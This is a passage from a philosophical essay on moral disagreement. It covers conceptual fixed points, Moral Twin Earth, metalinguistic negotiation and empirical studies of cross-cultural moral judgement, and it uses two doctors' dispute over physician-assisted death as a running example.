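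Some of the best examples on the other side are already conditionals. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau offer "If God exists, then God is a conscious being" as a likely conceptual truth. In *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points*, Kyriacou argues that there are similar fixed points about knowledge and belief. His clearest case is that knowledge entails truth, which means that if anyone knows something, it is true. A sceptic who thinks that nobody knows anything can accept this conditional.

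Cuneo and Shafer-Landau deny that a conceptual truth about wrongness implies that there is a property of wrongness, which gives them a possible answer. Perhaps slaughter can be wrong without the world containing anything extra, and the fixed points need not be conditional. Evers and Streumer reply by imagining an anti-moralist, who has no concept of wrongness but has another concept, anti-wrongness, that plays the same part in her life. She avoids acts that she judges anti-wrong and blames people who do them. She regards it as a conceptual truth that it is anti-wrong to stop people from slaughtering others for fun.

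If our concept and the ordinary facts about a killing are enough to make it wrong, then her concept and the ordinary facts about a rescue seem enough to make the rescue anti-wrong. If we say that she should use our concept, she can reply that we anti-should use hers. Most non-naturalists would defend our concept by saying that some acts really have the property of wrongness and none has the property of anti-wrongness. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could say this too, but their answer would then depend on the property, and the appeal to concepts would serve no purpose.

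This is the most damaging objection because it does not depend on how clever or fair-minded error theorists are. It does not undermine the conditional claims, which still limit what a competent person can deny. It would be very hard to understand someone who said that if anything is wrong, it is kindness, and that killing for fun is fine.

### Knowing what one ought to do

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think we know the fixed points by understanding the concepts involved, the same way we know that whatever is actual is possible. If they are right, it is no accident that our beliefs about the fixed points are true.

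Werner objects that explanations of this kind lose their connection to what we really ought to do, and the anti-moralist illustrates this. She is as competent with "anti-wrong" as we are with "wrong", so if competence guarantees us some true beliefs about wrongness, it should guarantee her some about anti-wrongness. But these guarantees don't settle which concept to live by. A person could know by reflection that slaughter is wrong in our sense and still ask whether to care about that or about something else.

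Cuneo and Shafer-Landau imagine a rival system called "schmorality", which leaves out some of the fixed points, and ask why we should follow morality instead. They decline to answer, partly because the question would need its own essay and partly because every moral realist faces it. Setting the question aside is fair, but it means that even if the fixed points are conceptual truths, they settle which claims count as moral and leave open whether those claims bind anyone.

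Philosophers are still working on the proposal. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have since written *The Moral Universe* with John Bengson. At *Exploring The Moral Universe*, a Harvard University workshop on the book in October 2025, Sarah McGrath spoke about how people could know the fixed points.

### An error theorist on the ward

Suppose an error theorist joins the hospital where the oncologist and the palliative-care physician work. Before each ethics committee meeting, she predicts which acts her colleagues will all condemn and which they will excuse, and she is always right. She also predicted that the two doctors would disagree about the lethal prescription, and she can give each one's reasons. But she thinks that no act is wrong, including the ones they all condemn.

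An error theorist's ability to predict moral verdicts would not by itself prove that she has the concept of wrongness. A man with no moral feelings might learn to predict his neighbours' verdicts without understanding them. Kyriacou notes that some psychologists and philosophers think psychopaths process a word like "kill" much as other people process "table". If so, they may lack some moral concepts. But killing for fun seems wrong to the error theorist too, she can extend the pattern to cases nobody has discussed, and she can explain why she thinks the appearance is misleading. Similarly, an atheist who has studied a church's doctrine for years may know better than its members what would count as blasphemy, and we don't suspect him of lacking the concept.

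Kyriacou accepts that error theorists apply moral concepts reliably. The proposal can call an error theorist deficient only for accepting an unsound argument, and she and the non-naturalists disagree about whether the argument is unsound. It is better to say that they share a concept but have different theories about whether anything falls under it.

### Epicurus and the people without a treaty

Epicurus is a harder case because he thought that justice extends only to people who make compacts. If raiders slaughtered for fun a people who had made no compacts, he would have to say that the raiders had done them no injustice.

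Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would apparently think Epicurus has a confused grasp of wrongness, since their example of such confusion is the belief that "wrong" does not apply to acts against an out-group. But Epicurus's doctrine is about justice, while the fixed point is about wrongness. The only one of their ten examples that mentions justice is that, other things being equal, one should act justly if doing so requires no sacrifice. Epicurus could accept that, because it leaves open who is owed justice. He could also condemn the raiders for cruelty or for wanting the wrong things.

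If his only objections to the raid were that it would make enemies and trouble the raiders' peace of mind, his case would look worse, because he would be giving only prudential advice where Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think any moral code must condemn the act. The surviving sources don't settle whether he had other objections. Even if he had none, he would not resemble someone who had failed to learn a word, because his view of outsiders follows from a theory of what justice is for. Someone who finds that view monstrous can treat it as a strong objection to the theory.

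The phrase "fellow person" raises a similar difficulty. Many people have probably agreed that one must not slaughter one's fellows for fun while disagreeing about who their fellows are. The limits that Plato's Socrates set on war, for example, protected only fellow Greeks. The fixed point does not settle who counts as a fellow, and disagreement about that has done far more harm than disagreement about the fixed point itself.

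### The trainee and the two doctors

Treating the denial of a single fixed point as decisive would be too strict. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that someone who rejects one is an incompetent moral thinker only to that extent, and that someone who rejects a large number is not thinking about morality at all, but they set no threshold. Swinburne's definition of moral goodness in *How to Define ‘Moral Realism’* (2024) is similarly lenient, requiring a system of moral principles to include "almost all" of certain fixed points. This allows for a thinker like Epicurus, whose theory may require him to reject one.

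The fixed points are most useful for testing the trainee, whose verdicts on serious crimes match the doctors'. The law often allows people to humiliate others for pleasure, or to break a promise to a friend because keeping it has become inconvenient. If the trainee says there is nothing wrong with these acts and has no theory to explain why, that is good evidence that he has not grasped the concept. If he had a theory, his colleagues would need to hear it before deciding whether he had grasped it.

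Both doctors would easily pass the same test. They agree that it is wrong to humiliate a patient for fun and that there is a moral reason to relieve distress when doing so is easy. None of the ten claims mentions a dying woman who asks for a lethal drug, and none obviously implies an answer to her request. If the palliative physician wanted to add that a healer must never supply the means of death, he would have to explain why so many doctors who understand that claim and accept the rest of the list can deny it without bewildering anyone.

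## Can people mean different things by "right" and still disagree?

When two people use the same word for different things, both may be competent, but they may have nothing to disagree about. Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, imagines one man saying footballers may pass the ball by punching it and another saying they may not. The first is thinking of Australian football and the second of soccer. Both are right, and the argument ends when they notice they are talking about different games.

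Robinson then imagines two people arguing about voluntary euthanasia. One says it is always wrong, because human life is sacrosanct on his concept of what is right. The other says that on his concept, what is right is what maximises well-being and minimises suffering while respecting values such as autonomy, so euthanasia is often right. If we take them at their word, they have two concepts, just as the football fans do, but hardly anyone would tell them they have nothing to argue about. The oncologist and the palliative-care physician could easily describe their dispute in the same way.

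Many philosophers infer that people who really disagree must mean the same thing by their words. Others think people can disagree even when they mean different things by "right". If so, a moral dispute could come from a difference in meaning even though both sides are competent and have good reason to keep arguing.

### The missionary and the scalp collectors

R. M. Hare gave the best-known early example in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals who, like him, use "good" as their most general word of praise. He applies it to meek and gentle people, while they apply it to people who are bold and collect more scalps than average. They understand that he is commending people and are surprised only by whom he commends. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) discuss the case at length in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, but reject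 its stereotype of native peoples.

Hare argued that people who apply "good" to very different things can still disagree, because they all use the word to commend. He imagined a missionary among islanders who collect scalps. If the meaning of "good" depended on what speakers apply it to, the missionary's word would mean, among other things, "doing no murder", and the islanders' would mean "productive of maximum scalps". Both could then be speaking the truth, and they would not be disagreeing. Hare thought they plainly do disagree. Since they agree about almost nothing except that "good" commends, he concluded that commending is the main part of its meaning.

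In *Moral realism, disagreement, and conceptual ethics*, Klenk (2021) sets out the general argument as a problem for moral realists, who usually hold that moral judgements are beliefs. If they are beliefs, and two people apply a moral word by different rules, then the charitable interpretation is that they mean different things by it and therefore do not disagree. But they do disagree, so at least one of the argument's premises must be false. Hare rejected the claim that moral judgements are mainly beliefs. A realist can instead deny that the two people mean different things, or deny that people who mean different things cannot disagree.

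### Moral Twin Earth

Richard Boyd, an American realist, argued in 1988 that moral words work like scientific ones. Goldsmiths could talk about gold without knowing its inner nature because gold itself, through a long chain of causes, shaped how they used the word. Similarly, he thought that "good" refers to whatever natural property regulates our use of the word in a way that tends to make our beliefs about what is good more accurate over time. He took this property to be a cluster of things that satisfy human needs and support one another. People with very different lists of good things could therefore mean the same thing by "good", which Boyd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called "a single objective property".

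In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who had imagined a planet just like ours except that a different liquid, XYZ, takes the place of water in its lakes and taps. Putnam thought visitors from Earth would say that the local word "water" means XYZ, rather than accuse the inhabitants of having false beliefs about water.

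Moral Twin Earth is also just like Earth. Its inhabitants use "good" and "right" to think about people's well-being, usually act on their judgements about what is right, and treat those judgements as especially important. But a different natural property regulates their use of the words. In the usual version, our moral judgements mostly track the consequences of acts, and theirs mostly track duties. Suppose an Earthling says that it is sometimes right to lie to make people happy, and a Twin Earthling says that it never is. On Boyd's theory, their words refer to different properties, so both statements could be true. Horgan and Timmons thought it far more natural to say that the two have different moral beliefs, and concluded that Boyd's theory was false.

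The intuition depends on how similar the two planets are. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow imagine people who call an act "right" only if it involves plenty of cardiovascular activity, and who say that "obligatory" acts promote fat loss. We would conclude that they were talking about exercise.

Some realists accept the intuition and look for a theory of meaning that fits it. Ralph Wedgwood's version of conceptual role semantics explains a moral word by its place in practical reasoning. Very roughly, anyone who accepts "I ought to do this" is committed to planning to do it. The Twin Earthlings' word has the same role, so it has the same meaning, and the inhabitants of at least one planet have false beliefs about what people ought to do. This keeps Hare's insight about the practical use of moral words without giving up moral truth. But Wedgwood needs to explain how a role in planning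 could pick out the same property on both planets when their inhabitants plan so differently.

Mark van Roojen and others appeal to reference magnetism, an idea from the work of David Lewis. Some properties mark real divisions in the world, and words tend to refer to these properties even when speakers' use fits them imperfectly. If one village mistakenly calls pyrite "gold" and another refuses to call white gold "gold", both can still be talking about the same metal. Perhaps the word "right" likewise refers to the same property on both planets. This explanation requires a moral property of that kind, which an error theorist would deny exists. Even a realist might doubt that this tendency is strong enough to outweigh large differences in use.

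### Are we any good at judging an imaginary language?

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, thinks that realists should not try to accommodate the intuition, because it is poor evidence about meaning. Putnam asked English speakers whether an English word, "water", applies to an unfamiliar liquid. If competence with a word includes knowing what it applies to, their answers are evidence about its meaning. Horgan and Timmons instead ask English speakers whether a word in a language nobody speaks means the same as an English word. Competence in English does not obviously include the ability to translate that language.

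Dowell supports this with facts about how children learn words. An average child knows about sixty thousand words by the end of high school, many of them learned from a single encounter. Children pick up moral words early. If competence with "right" required knowing which similarities in use would make a foreign word mean the same thing, children would need the skills of a field linguist before they could tell their friends that something wasn't right. Competence is more plausibly the ability to use the word to communicate and coordinate with other people.

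This is a good reason to distrust a confident judgement that speakers on the two planets mean the same thing by "right", but a weaker reason to distrust the judgement that they are in conflict. Dowell treats the disagreement as one about truth, which does depend on what the words mean. But we can often see that people are in conflict without translating everything they say. If a man keeps pulling a stranger away from a bottle of lethal drugs, he disagrees with her about something, whatever languages they speak.

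Elliott and Isserow defend analytic naturalism, the view that a moral word gets its meaning from its role in a community's "folk moral theory", roughly the principles that best explain its members' moral thought and behavior. "Obligatory" refers to whatever property best fits that role. Communities with different theories may therefore mean different things by the word, so analytic naturalism seems especially vulnerable to Moral Twin Earth.

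In their version, Sonya from Earth says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano from another world says it is not. Elliott and Isserow accept, for the sake of argument, that each statement is true in its speaker's language. But both communities connect their word "obligatory" with especially weighty reasons. So Sonya thinks there are usually weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give to charity, and Kano thinks there are not. They can both understand this claim, and they can't both be right about it.

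A critic could say that Sonya and Kano might also mean different things by "reason". Elliott and Isserow answer that two communities' theories of reasons would still have to connect with behaviour, motivation and feeling in similar ways, and that if two such theories recommend different acts, they will probably conflict about the facts. This answer is less convincing, because both theories could fit all the facts if Sonya's connects reasons only with what moves people on Earth and Kano's only with what moves people on his world.

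Elliott and Isserow are more persuasive about competence. Horgan and Timmons objected that on analytic naturalism, people with different folk theories could not have each other's concepts. Elliott and Isserow reply that Sonya can learn what Kano's theory claims and think with its concepts without believing it. If she couldn't, she could never question her own community's theory either.

### Do people think that someone has to be wrong?

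Most of these arguments rely on philosophers' own sense of when people disagree. Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, tested other people's judgements in three online experiments. Everyone in the first two read about Dylan, who buys an expensive new knife and tests its sharpness by stabbing a random passer-by. A speaker says Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and Jim, an American, replies that what Dylan did was morally wrong. Depending on the version, the first speaker is someone from Jim's own culture, a member of a tribe in the Amazon, or an extraterrestrial.

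Khoo and Knobe asked some participants whether at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect, and asked the others about disagreement. In the first experiment (248 participants), they asked the second group whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject the other claim by saying "No". In the second (521 participants), they asked directly whether the speakers disagreed. A third experiment (299 participants) compared the extraterrestrial's view of Dylan with an extraterrestrial's claim that Napoleon used to go into battle on a helicopter. The table gives participants' average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

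| Experiment | First speaker and topic | "No" is appropriate, or they disagree | At least one must be incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person from Jim's culture, on Dylan | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 1 | Amazonian, on Dylan | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | Extraterrestrial, on Dylan | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 2 | Person from Jim's culture, on Dylan | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 | Amazonian, on Dylan | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | Extraterrestrial, on Dylan | 5.8 | 4.2 |
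| 3 | Extraterrestrial, on Dylan | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 3 | Extraterrestrial, on Napoleon | 5.6 | 5.2 |

People generally thought that the speakers disagreed, even when one was an extraterrestrial, but they were much less sure that one of them had to be wrong. They readily agreed that someone had to be wrong when the dispute was about Napoleon, so they were not just reluctant to fault extraterrestrials. Khoo and Knobe conclude that theories of moral language should allow for disagreements in which neither claim has to be false.

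The results are weaker than that conclusion suggests. Each participant answered only one of the two questions, so no one said both that the speakers disagreed and that neither need be wrong. The averages for the extraterrestrial are also close to the midpoint of 4, which suggests that people were divided or unsure. The gap between answers to the two questions appears to widen as the speaker becomes more alien, but this trend was not statistically significant in either of the first two experiments.

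Participants might also have taken "incorrect" to mean "unjustified". Khoo and Knobe doubt this because, in an earlier study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, people called a false statement incorrect even when the speaker had good reason to make it.

Khoo and Knobe don't claim that their participants were right. People's answers can reveal how they understand a word even when the answers are false. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would presumably say that anyone who sees nothing wrong in stabbing a passer-by to test a knife has a conceptual deficiency, and no survey could refute that claim. But the experiments make it risky to infer from people's disagreement that one of them must have said something false, and that inference was important to the case against Boyd.

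Khoo and Knobe suggest that two speakers can disagree without either having to be wrong because they are making conflicting proposals. When one friend says "Let's get a coffee" and another says "No, let's get a beer", they disagree, but neither has said anything true or false. An assertion is also a kind of proposal, since the speaker is asking listeners to take something for granted from then on. So Jim and the extraterrestrial could be making incompatible proposals even if both their statements are true. In *It's common sense*, Kürthy, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2023) go further and argue that people can disagree without believing anything.

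### Arguing about how to use a word

Plunkett and Sundell suggest, more specifically, that people in a moral dispute are often arguing about how to use a word, although they don't say so and may not realise it. Plunkett and Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation. In one of their examples, two cooks taste the same chilli, and one calls it spicy while the other says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes but may set different thresholds for calling a dish "spicy". They have a reason to argue about the threshold, because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy usually stop adding spice.

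In their torture example, two speakers in a policy debate disagree about whether waterboarding is torture. The one who says it is follows the United Nations definition, which includes inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. The other follows a definition formerly used by the US Justice Department, which required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. If each uses the word according to his definition, and waterboarding meets only the first, then both statements are true. But people condemn whatever they call torture, so each speaker is also recommending a way of treating prisoners by his use of the word, and these recommendations conflict.

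Disputes about words can also be pointless. If an Englishman says that burgers come with chips, and an American disagrees because he thinks the Englishman means crisps, they just need a translation. But if the two work for a catering company and are deciding what to print on the menu, they may have good reason to keep arguing about which word to use after they understand each other.

Plunkett and Sundell apply this to Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that "morally right" means "maximising overall utility" on Earth and "in accord with the Categorical Imperative" (Kant's supreme principle of morality) on Twin Earth. An Earthling and a Twin Earthling can still argue about which concept should guide how people treat one another and hold one another responsible. They disagree even if they never meet, because each already has a view on the question.

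This explanation has a problem with the most basic words, such as "should". When the speakers argue about how people should use "torture", they need to mean the same thing by "should". If they don't, Plunkett and Sundell could suggest that they are negotiating how to use "should". But that is a dispute about how people *should* use "should", so the original problem returns. Evers and Streumer's anti-moralist, who thinks that we "anti-should" use her concepts, could raise this objection.

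Plunkett and Sundell partly concede this, allowing that people who disagree about the most basic evaluative words may have to share a meaning. They reply that the objection does not apply to words such as "torture" or "morally obligatory" if these are explained in terms of more basic ones, and that philosophers have not agreed which words are basic. That is fair, but it leaves most of these negotiations dependent on at least one shared concept of what to do. The alternative is to return to something like Hare's view and say that the two sides ultimately just have conflicting attitudes or plans.

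Klenk proposes a factual standard that might help realists. He thinks that moral language evolved to promote cooperation, and that people negotiate the use of moral words to find better ways of cooperating. He cites a study by Oliver Curry and colleagues of ethnographic records from 60 societies, which found 962 moral evaluations of cooperative behaviour, 99.9 percent of them positive. This is good evidence that people nearly everywhere praise cooperation, but it does not show that they argue about words to achieve it. The two doctors could agree about which policy would help their hospital cooperate best and still disagree about whether to write the prescription.

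### Concepts that people are supposed to argue about

The British philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that endless argument could be part of using a concept properly. In a 1956 paper, he called concepts such as democracy, art and social justice "essentially contested". People use these concepts to credit something with a valuable and complicated achievement, and they can reasonably disagree about which parts of that achievement matter most. One person may value democracy mainly for majority rule and another for equal participation. New circumstances can also change what counts as such an achievement. Competent users know that others contest their use of the concept, and defend it with arguments and evidence.

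Gallie imagined a sport with no final match and no official judges. Each team has its own style, and its supporters try to persuade everyone else that it plays best and deserves to be called "the champions". A spectator who insisted that the title belongs to the team with the fastest bowlers, and that there was nothing to discuss, would not fully understand how the title works. Similarly, a person who thinks "democracy" means majority voting and that no sensible person could ask for more may understand the word less well than the people arguing about it.

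But a long argument does not show that people share a concept. Robinson's football fans could argue for a century about whether players may punch the ball and still be talking about two different games. Gallie saw the problem and added that the rival uses must descend from an exemplar whose authority everyone accepts, as supporters might all admire one early team. This helps with a tradition that has a recognised founder, but it helps less with justice, since nobody can name the just person or city that Plato, Epicurus and Rawls were all trying to live up to. And if people disagree about what made the exemplar admirable, we again have to ask whether they are admiring the same thing.

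Gallie gives us reason to think the two doctors share a concept of good medicine when they both appeal to the same tradition of caring for the dying, and each tries to show the other that it supports his or her side. This is a better reason than the length of their argument, which doesn't establish that they share a concept.

### Which disputes are about meaning?

A difference in meaning best explains a dispute when each side can accept that the other's statement is true as the other side means it, and both would agree about the case if they described it without the disputed word. The dispute about chips and confusion over whether "aid in dying" means hospice care or lethal drugs both fit this description. Cicero's charge that Epicurus used "pleasure" in a private sense partly fits it.

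The waterboarding dispute is only partly about the meaning of "torture". Each speaker can admit that the other has applied a definition of the word correctly, but after they stop using it, they might still disagree about whether interrogators may waterboard a prisoner.

Hare's missionary and islanders both use "good" to commend, but they seem to agree about very few cases, so they would probably fail Irwin's test for sharing a concept. It is clearer that they are in conflict about how to live than that they have two theories of the same thing. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth agree with us about far more, including which considerations matter, so unless we already accept a theory like Boyd's, we have little reason to say they mean something else by "right".

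The dispute between the oncologist and the palliative physician fits a difference of theory even better. They belong to one community, treat each other's arguments as relevant, and would still disagree if they stopped using the word "wrong". The palliative physician would not be satisfied if the oncologist told him the prescription was permissible in her sense of the word, because he thinks she would be doing something no doctor should do.

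The two explanations can also apply to the same dispute. Someone's reason for preferring the Justice Department's definition of torture will probably depend on a view about what a state may do to its prisoners. An opponent can understand both definitions perfectly and still reject that view. The two would then mean different things by "torture" because they hold different theories of how to treat people.

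## How much moral disagreement would survive full information and good reasoning?

The oncologist and the palliative-care physician might come to agree even if they now hold different theories, because people sometimes give up a theory when they learn it depends on a mistake. Many moral realists think few disagreements are radical, so few would survive the best conditions for inquiry that people could reach, but many of their critics think plenty would. Nobody has put two people in those conditions, so both sides have to infer what would happen from how people disagree in worse ones.

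### Ordinary causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* quotes the moral realist Richard Boyd's prediction that "agreement on nonmoral issues would eliminate almost all disagreement" about everyday moral questions. Two people who argue about the death penalty, for instance, may really disagree about whether it deters murder. Other disputes may be only apparent. If one society accepts polygamy and another condemns it, they may be applying the same basic principle to different conditions.

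Thomas Nagel suggested that self-interest could explain why people disagree more about ethics than about other subjects. Accepting a theory about the age of a rock rarely requires anyone to give up money or stop doing something they enjoy. David Brink added that most people have never reflected on their moral beliefs in the systematic way that reflective equilibrium requires.

Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that people still disagree about morality after reflection because secular moral reasoning is young. He thought religion had long constrained moral inquiry, much as it had held back the study of nature before the scientific revolution, so it was too early to give up hope of agreement. Epicurus developed a theory of justice without divine commands more than two thousand years ago, so secular ethics is not new. Parfit could answer that few people were free to continue that work for most of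 the time since. But his argument gives only a reason to wait, and it would be hard to say when we had waited long enough.

All these causes are real, and some moral disputes have ended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that realists such as Michael Smith cite slavery, which people once debated intensely. But the list of causes is long enough for a realist to find one in almost any dispute. A bias explains a disagreement away only if removing it would bring the parties closer together. The palliative physician may have a professional stake in his view, but he might oppose lethal prescriptions just as firmly if he had none.

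### Mackie and ways of life

J. L. Mackie, the error theorist, argued in 1977 that scientists disagree because they draw speculative conclusions from inadequate evidence, whereas moral codes vary because people live differently. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. In his view, this explained the variation better than the idea that everyone perceives the same objective values but most people perceive them very badly.

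Mackie's "argument from relativity" shows at most that we don't need moral facts to explain why moral codes vary. The best explanation of moral disagreement doesn't imply that there are no moral facts, though philosophers often take the argument to show that it does. People could approve of monogamy because they grew up with it, whether or not monogamy is in fact better. The argument could still matter if a wider theory of the same sort also explained why people have moral beliefs at all, and why they have come to agree about slavery. Realists would then lose some of their main reasons for believing in moral facts.

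A direct argument against realism also needs the premise that people can discover moral facts in good conditions. If they can, informed and careful people should tend to agree. Realists could deny the premise, but Russ Shafer-Landau, himself a realist, said that this would leave "a logically coherent position that contains about zero appeal". Most realists instead say that actual people are far from good conditions.

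Sampson replies differently in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, pointing out that arguments against realism use philosophical premises that excellent philosophers also disagree about. If disagreement among excellent inquirers casts doubt on a moral claim, it should cast doubt on those premises too. This is a good reason to distrust some of the arguments, but it does not bear on how much moral disagreement would survive good reasoning.

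### Brandt among the Hopi

The American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that different factual beliefs could not explain. Anthropologists had recorded very different moral codes, but they had seldom asked whether the differences came from different beliefs about gods or nature. So Brandt lived among the Hopi of the American Southwest and published his findings in 1954.

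Brandt's best-known example concerned animals. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them roughly, and the birds seldom lived long. "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this", one informant told him. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why nobody objected. But the Hopi he spoke to did not think animals were unable to feel pain, or that an afterlife would reward the birds for their suffering. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude".

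Michele Moody-Adams objected that actions and words have meanings specific to their culture, so an outsider cannot be sure that both sides are judging the same thing. Hare's missionary raised the same problem, but here the observer is real. The encyclopedia's *Moral Psychology*, which John Doris co-wrote, replies that if the difficulty were as bad as she thinks, realists could not cite observed agreement between cultures either. That seems right, and careful interviews can surely reveal something. But Brandt's conclusion depends on his having thought of every relevant belief. An interviewer can rule out the two explanations he asked about and still miss a third that his informants took for granted.

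### Honour and insult

Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) wanted a case in which differences of language and religion would matter less. They used research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on white men in the American South. Nisbett and Cohen thought the South had kept a culture of honour, in which a man who lets an insult pass loses standing. They traced it to settlers from the fringes of Britain who had lived by herding. Thieves could steal a herd, and where the law was weak, a reputation for violent retaliation helped deter them.

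In *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen describe an experiment in which employers across the United States received a letter from an invented job applicant. In one version, the applicant admitted to manslaughter. A man in a bar had boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside, and the man died in the fight. In the other version, the applicant had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but the two groups did not differ in their sympathy for the thief.

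In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues had a man bump into some students as they walked down a narrow hallway at the University of Michigan and call them an "asshole". Control students walked down the hallway undisturbed. In the first experiment, 83 white male students then finished a story in which a man makes passes at someone else's fiancée. In the second, the researchers tested the saliva of 173 students for cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, and testosterone, which they linked to aggression and dominance.

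| Group | Ended the story with violence or a threat | Average rise in cortisol | Average rise in testosterone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southerners, insulted | 75% | 79% | 12% |
| Southerners, not insulted | 20% | 42% | 4% |
| Northerners, insulted | 41% | 33% | 6% |
| Northerners, not insulted | 55% | 39% | 4% |

The insulted southerners stand out in every column. The students came from well-off families and the southerners had chosen to study in the North, so Cohen and colleagues suspected that northerners and southerners in a representative sample would differ more.

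Doris and Plakias argued that none of the usual realist explanations fits this disagreement. Northerners and southerners agree about what counts as an insult. Self-interest does not seem to explain the southerners' view, since the southern employers sympathized with a stranger from Michigan. There is also no independent evidence that southerners reason worse. Doris and Plakias therefore thought the disagreement would probably persist in ideal conditions.

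But the experiments may not have measured a moral disagreement. A man's cortisol can rise while he thinks that hitting someone would be wrong. The most sympathetic employer excused the killing without calling it right, telling the applicant that "anyone could probably be in the situation you were in". Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, similarly objected that northerners and southerners may differ only in how readily they forgive violence or how strongly they disapprove of it. The surveys are better evidence. White southern men were no more likely than others to endorse violence in general, but they were more willing to approve of a man who punched a drunken stranger for bumping into him and his wife.

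Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, grants that the groups may disagree and asks what produced their judgements. He draws on a psychological model by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, in which children absorb the norms around them without noticing and later apply them automatically. People can also reason about morality deliberately, but they seldom do. Many realists think people discover moral facts through reflective equilibrium, and automatic judgements are only its starting point. Fitzpatrick therefore argues that a conflict between two groups' unexamined judgements is little evidence of what they would think after using that method.

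Fitzpatrick makes the same reply about a second study that Doris and Plakias used. Kaiping Peng and colleagues asked American and Chinese students about a case in which the authorities frame an innocent man for a murder because a mob will riot and kill many people unless someone is punished. The Americans tended to say that this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say that it was right and that the mob was responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer. Fitzpatrick notes that the Chinese students, by blaming the mob, seemed to agree that something bad had happened to the man. The groups may share the values of liberty and public peace but rank them differently.

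Fitzpatrick's reply shows that the studies leave the realist's prediction untested, but it gives no reason to believe the prediction. Southerners who reflected might find honour less important or work out a better defence of it. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* takes the second possibility seriously, treating honour as a set of norms for competing over prestige that differs deeply from liberal morality but remains plausible in some settings. It concludes that there may be more than one sound set of values, which a realist could accept.

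### Accidents and intentions

A 2016 study by H. Clark Barrett and colleagues is the largest experiment on how people in different societies judge accidents, covering eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. People heard about a man who takes someone else's bag from a market, either by mistake or on purpose, and a man who puts insecticide in the local water, either knowing what it is or believing it is safe. In another story, a man punches someone because he wrongly but reasonably thinks his son is being attacked.

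People in Los Angeles thought a reasonable mistake excused these acts almost completely, but people in most of the other societies did not. In some societies, they judged a man who poisoned the water by mistake nearly or exactly as harshly as one who did it knowingly. This looks like disagreement about a basic moral principle, since everyone heard the same facts about what the man believed.

Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, warn against concluding that some societies ignore intentions. Every society in the study accepted some reasons for hitting a man, such as self-defence. Differences between societies in how people judged particular stories explained about twice as much of the variation as differences in the overall weight they gave to intention. Ethnographers have found that the weight given to intention also depends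 on the case in Madagascar. People there say that incest brings catastrophe on a village even if the couple did not know they were related, but they distinguish clearly between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and on purpose. Western law also holds people liable for some harms they did not intend or foresee.

So people in these societies seem to share the idea that intentions can affect blame and to disagree about when they do, as we would expect if they had one concept and different theories. But their disagreement need not be radical. In a study in Fiji by Rita McNamara and colleagues, indigenous Yasawa Islanders judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. When the experimenters directed people's attention to what the person in the story was thinking, the Yasawa Islanders' judgements changed more than the other groups' did. Part of the difference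 may therefore lie in what people notice first, and more reflection might reduce it.

### What philosophers agree about

Moral philosophers have time to learn the facts, know one another's arguments and have practised reasoning for years. If any group comes close to full information and good reasoning, it should be this one. Leiter thinks their long history of disagreement is the best evidence against moral realism.

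Professional philosophers are divided about moral theory. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 32 percent favoured deontology (which centres on duties), 31 percent consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and 37 percent virtue ethics (which starts from good character). Respondents could choose more than one. They agreed more on practical questions. About 75 percent thought capital punishment impermissible and 18 percent thought it permissible, while 82 percent accepted abortion in the first trimester and 13 percent did not. They were more divided about eating meat, which nearly half accepted, while about a quarter favoured vegetarianism and just under a fifth veganism.

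As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Boespflug (2025) found clear majorities on many questions that philosophers cite as examples of endless dispute. His first survey recruited 364 people with philosophy degrees, mostly ethicists, through philosophy blogs. To avoid relying on volunteers, he then invited 136 ethicists at randomly chosen American departments, and 48 replied. In the first survey, 85 percent of the specialists in punishment wanted capital punishment to be illegal. People split roughly evenly on only a minority of the survey's about one hundred questions, including which normative theory is best and whether abortion should be legal in the third trimester.

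The doctors' question was among those with a clear majority. Of the specialists in assisted death or euthanasia who took a side, 78 percent thought physician-assisted death permissible. The majorities in other groups are smaller. In *Bioethicists Today*, a survey of 824 bioethicists, 59 percent agreed that clinicians may help patients end their lives if they ask. Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026) reports that 63 percent of American adults have no moral problem with physician-assisted death. The 78 percent figure leaves out the undecided, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

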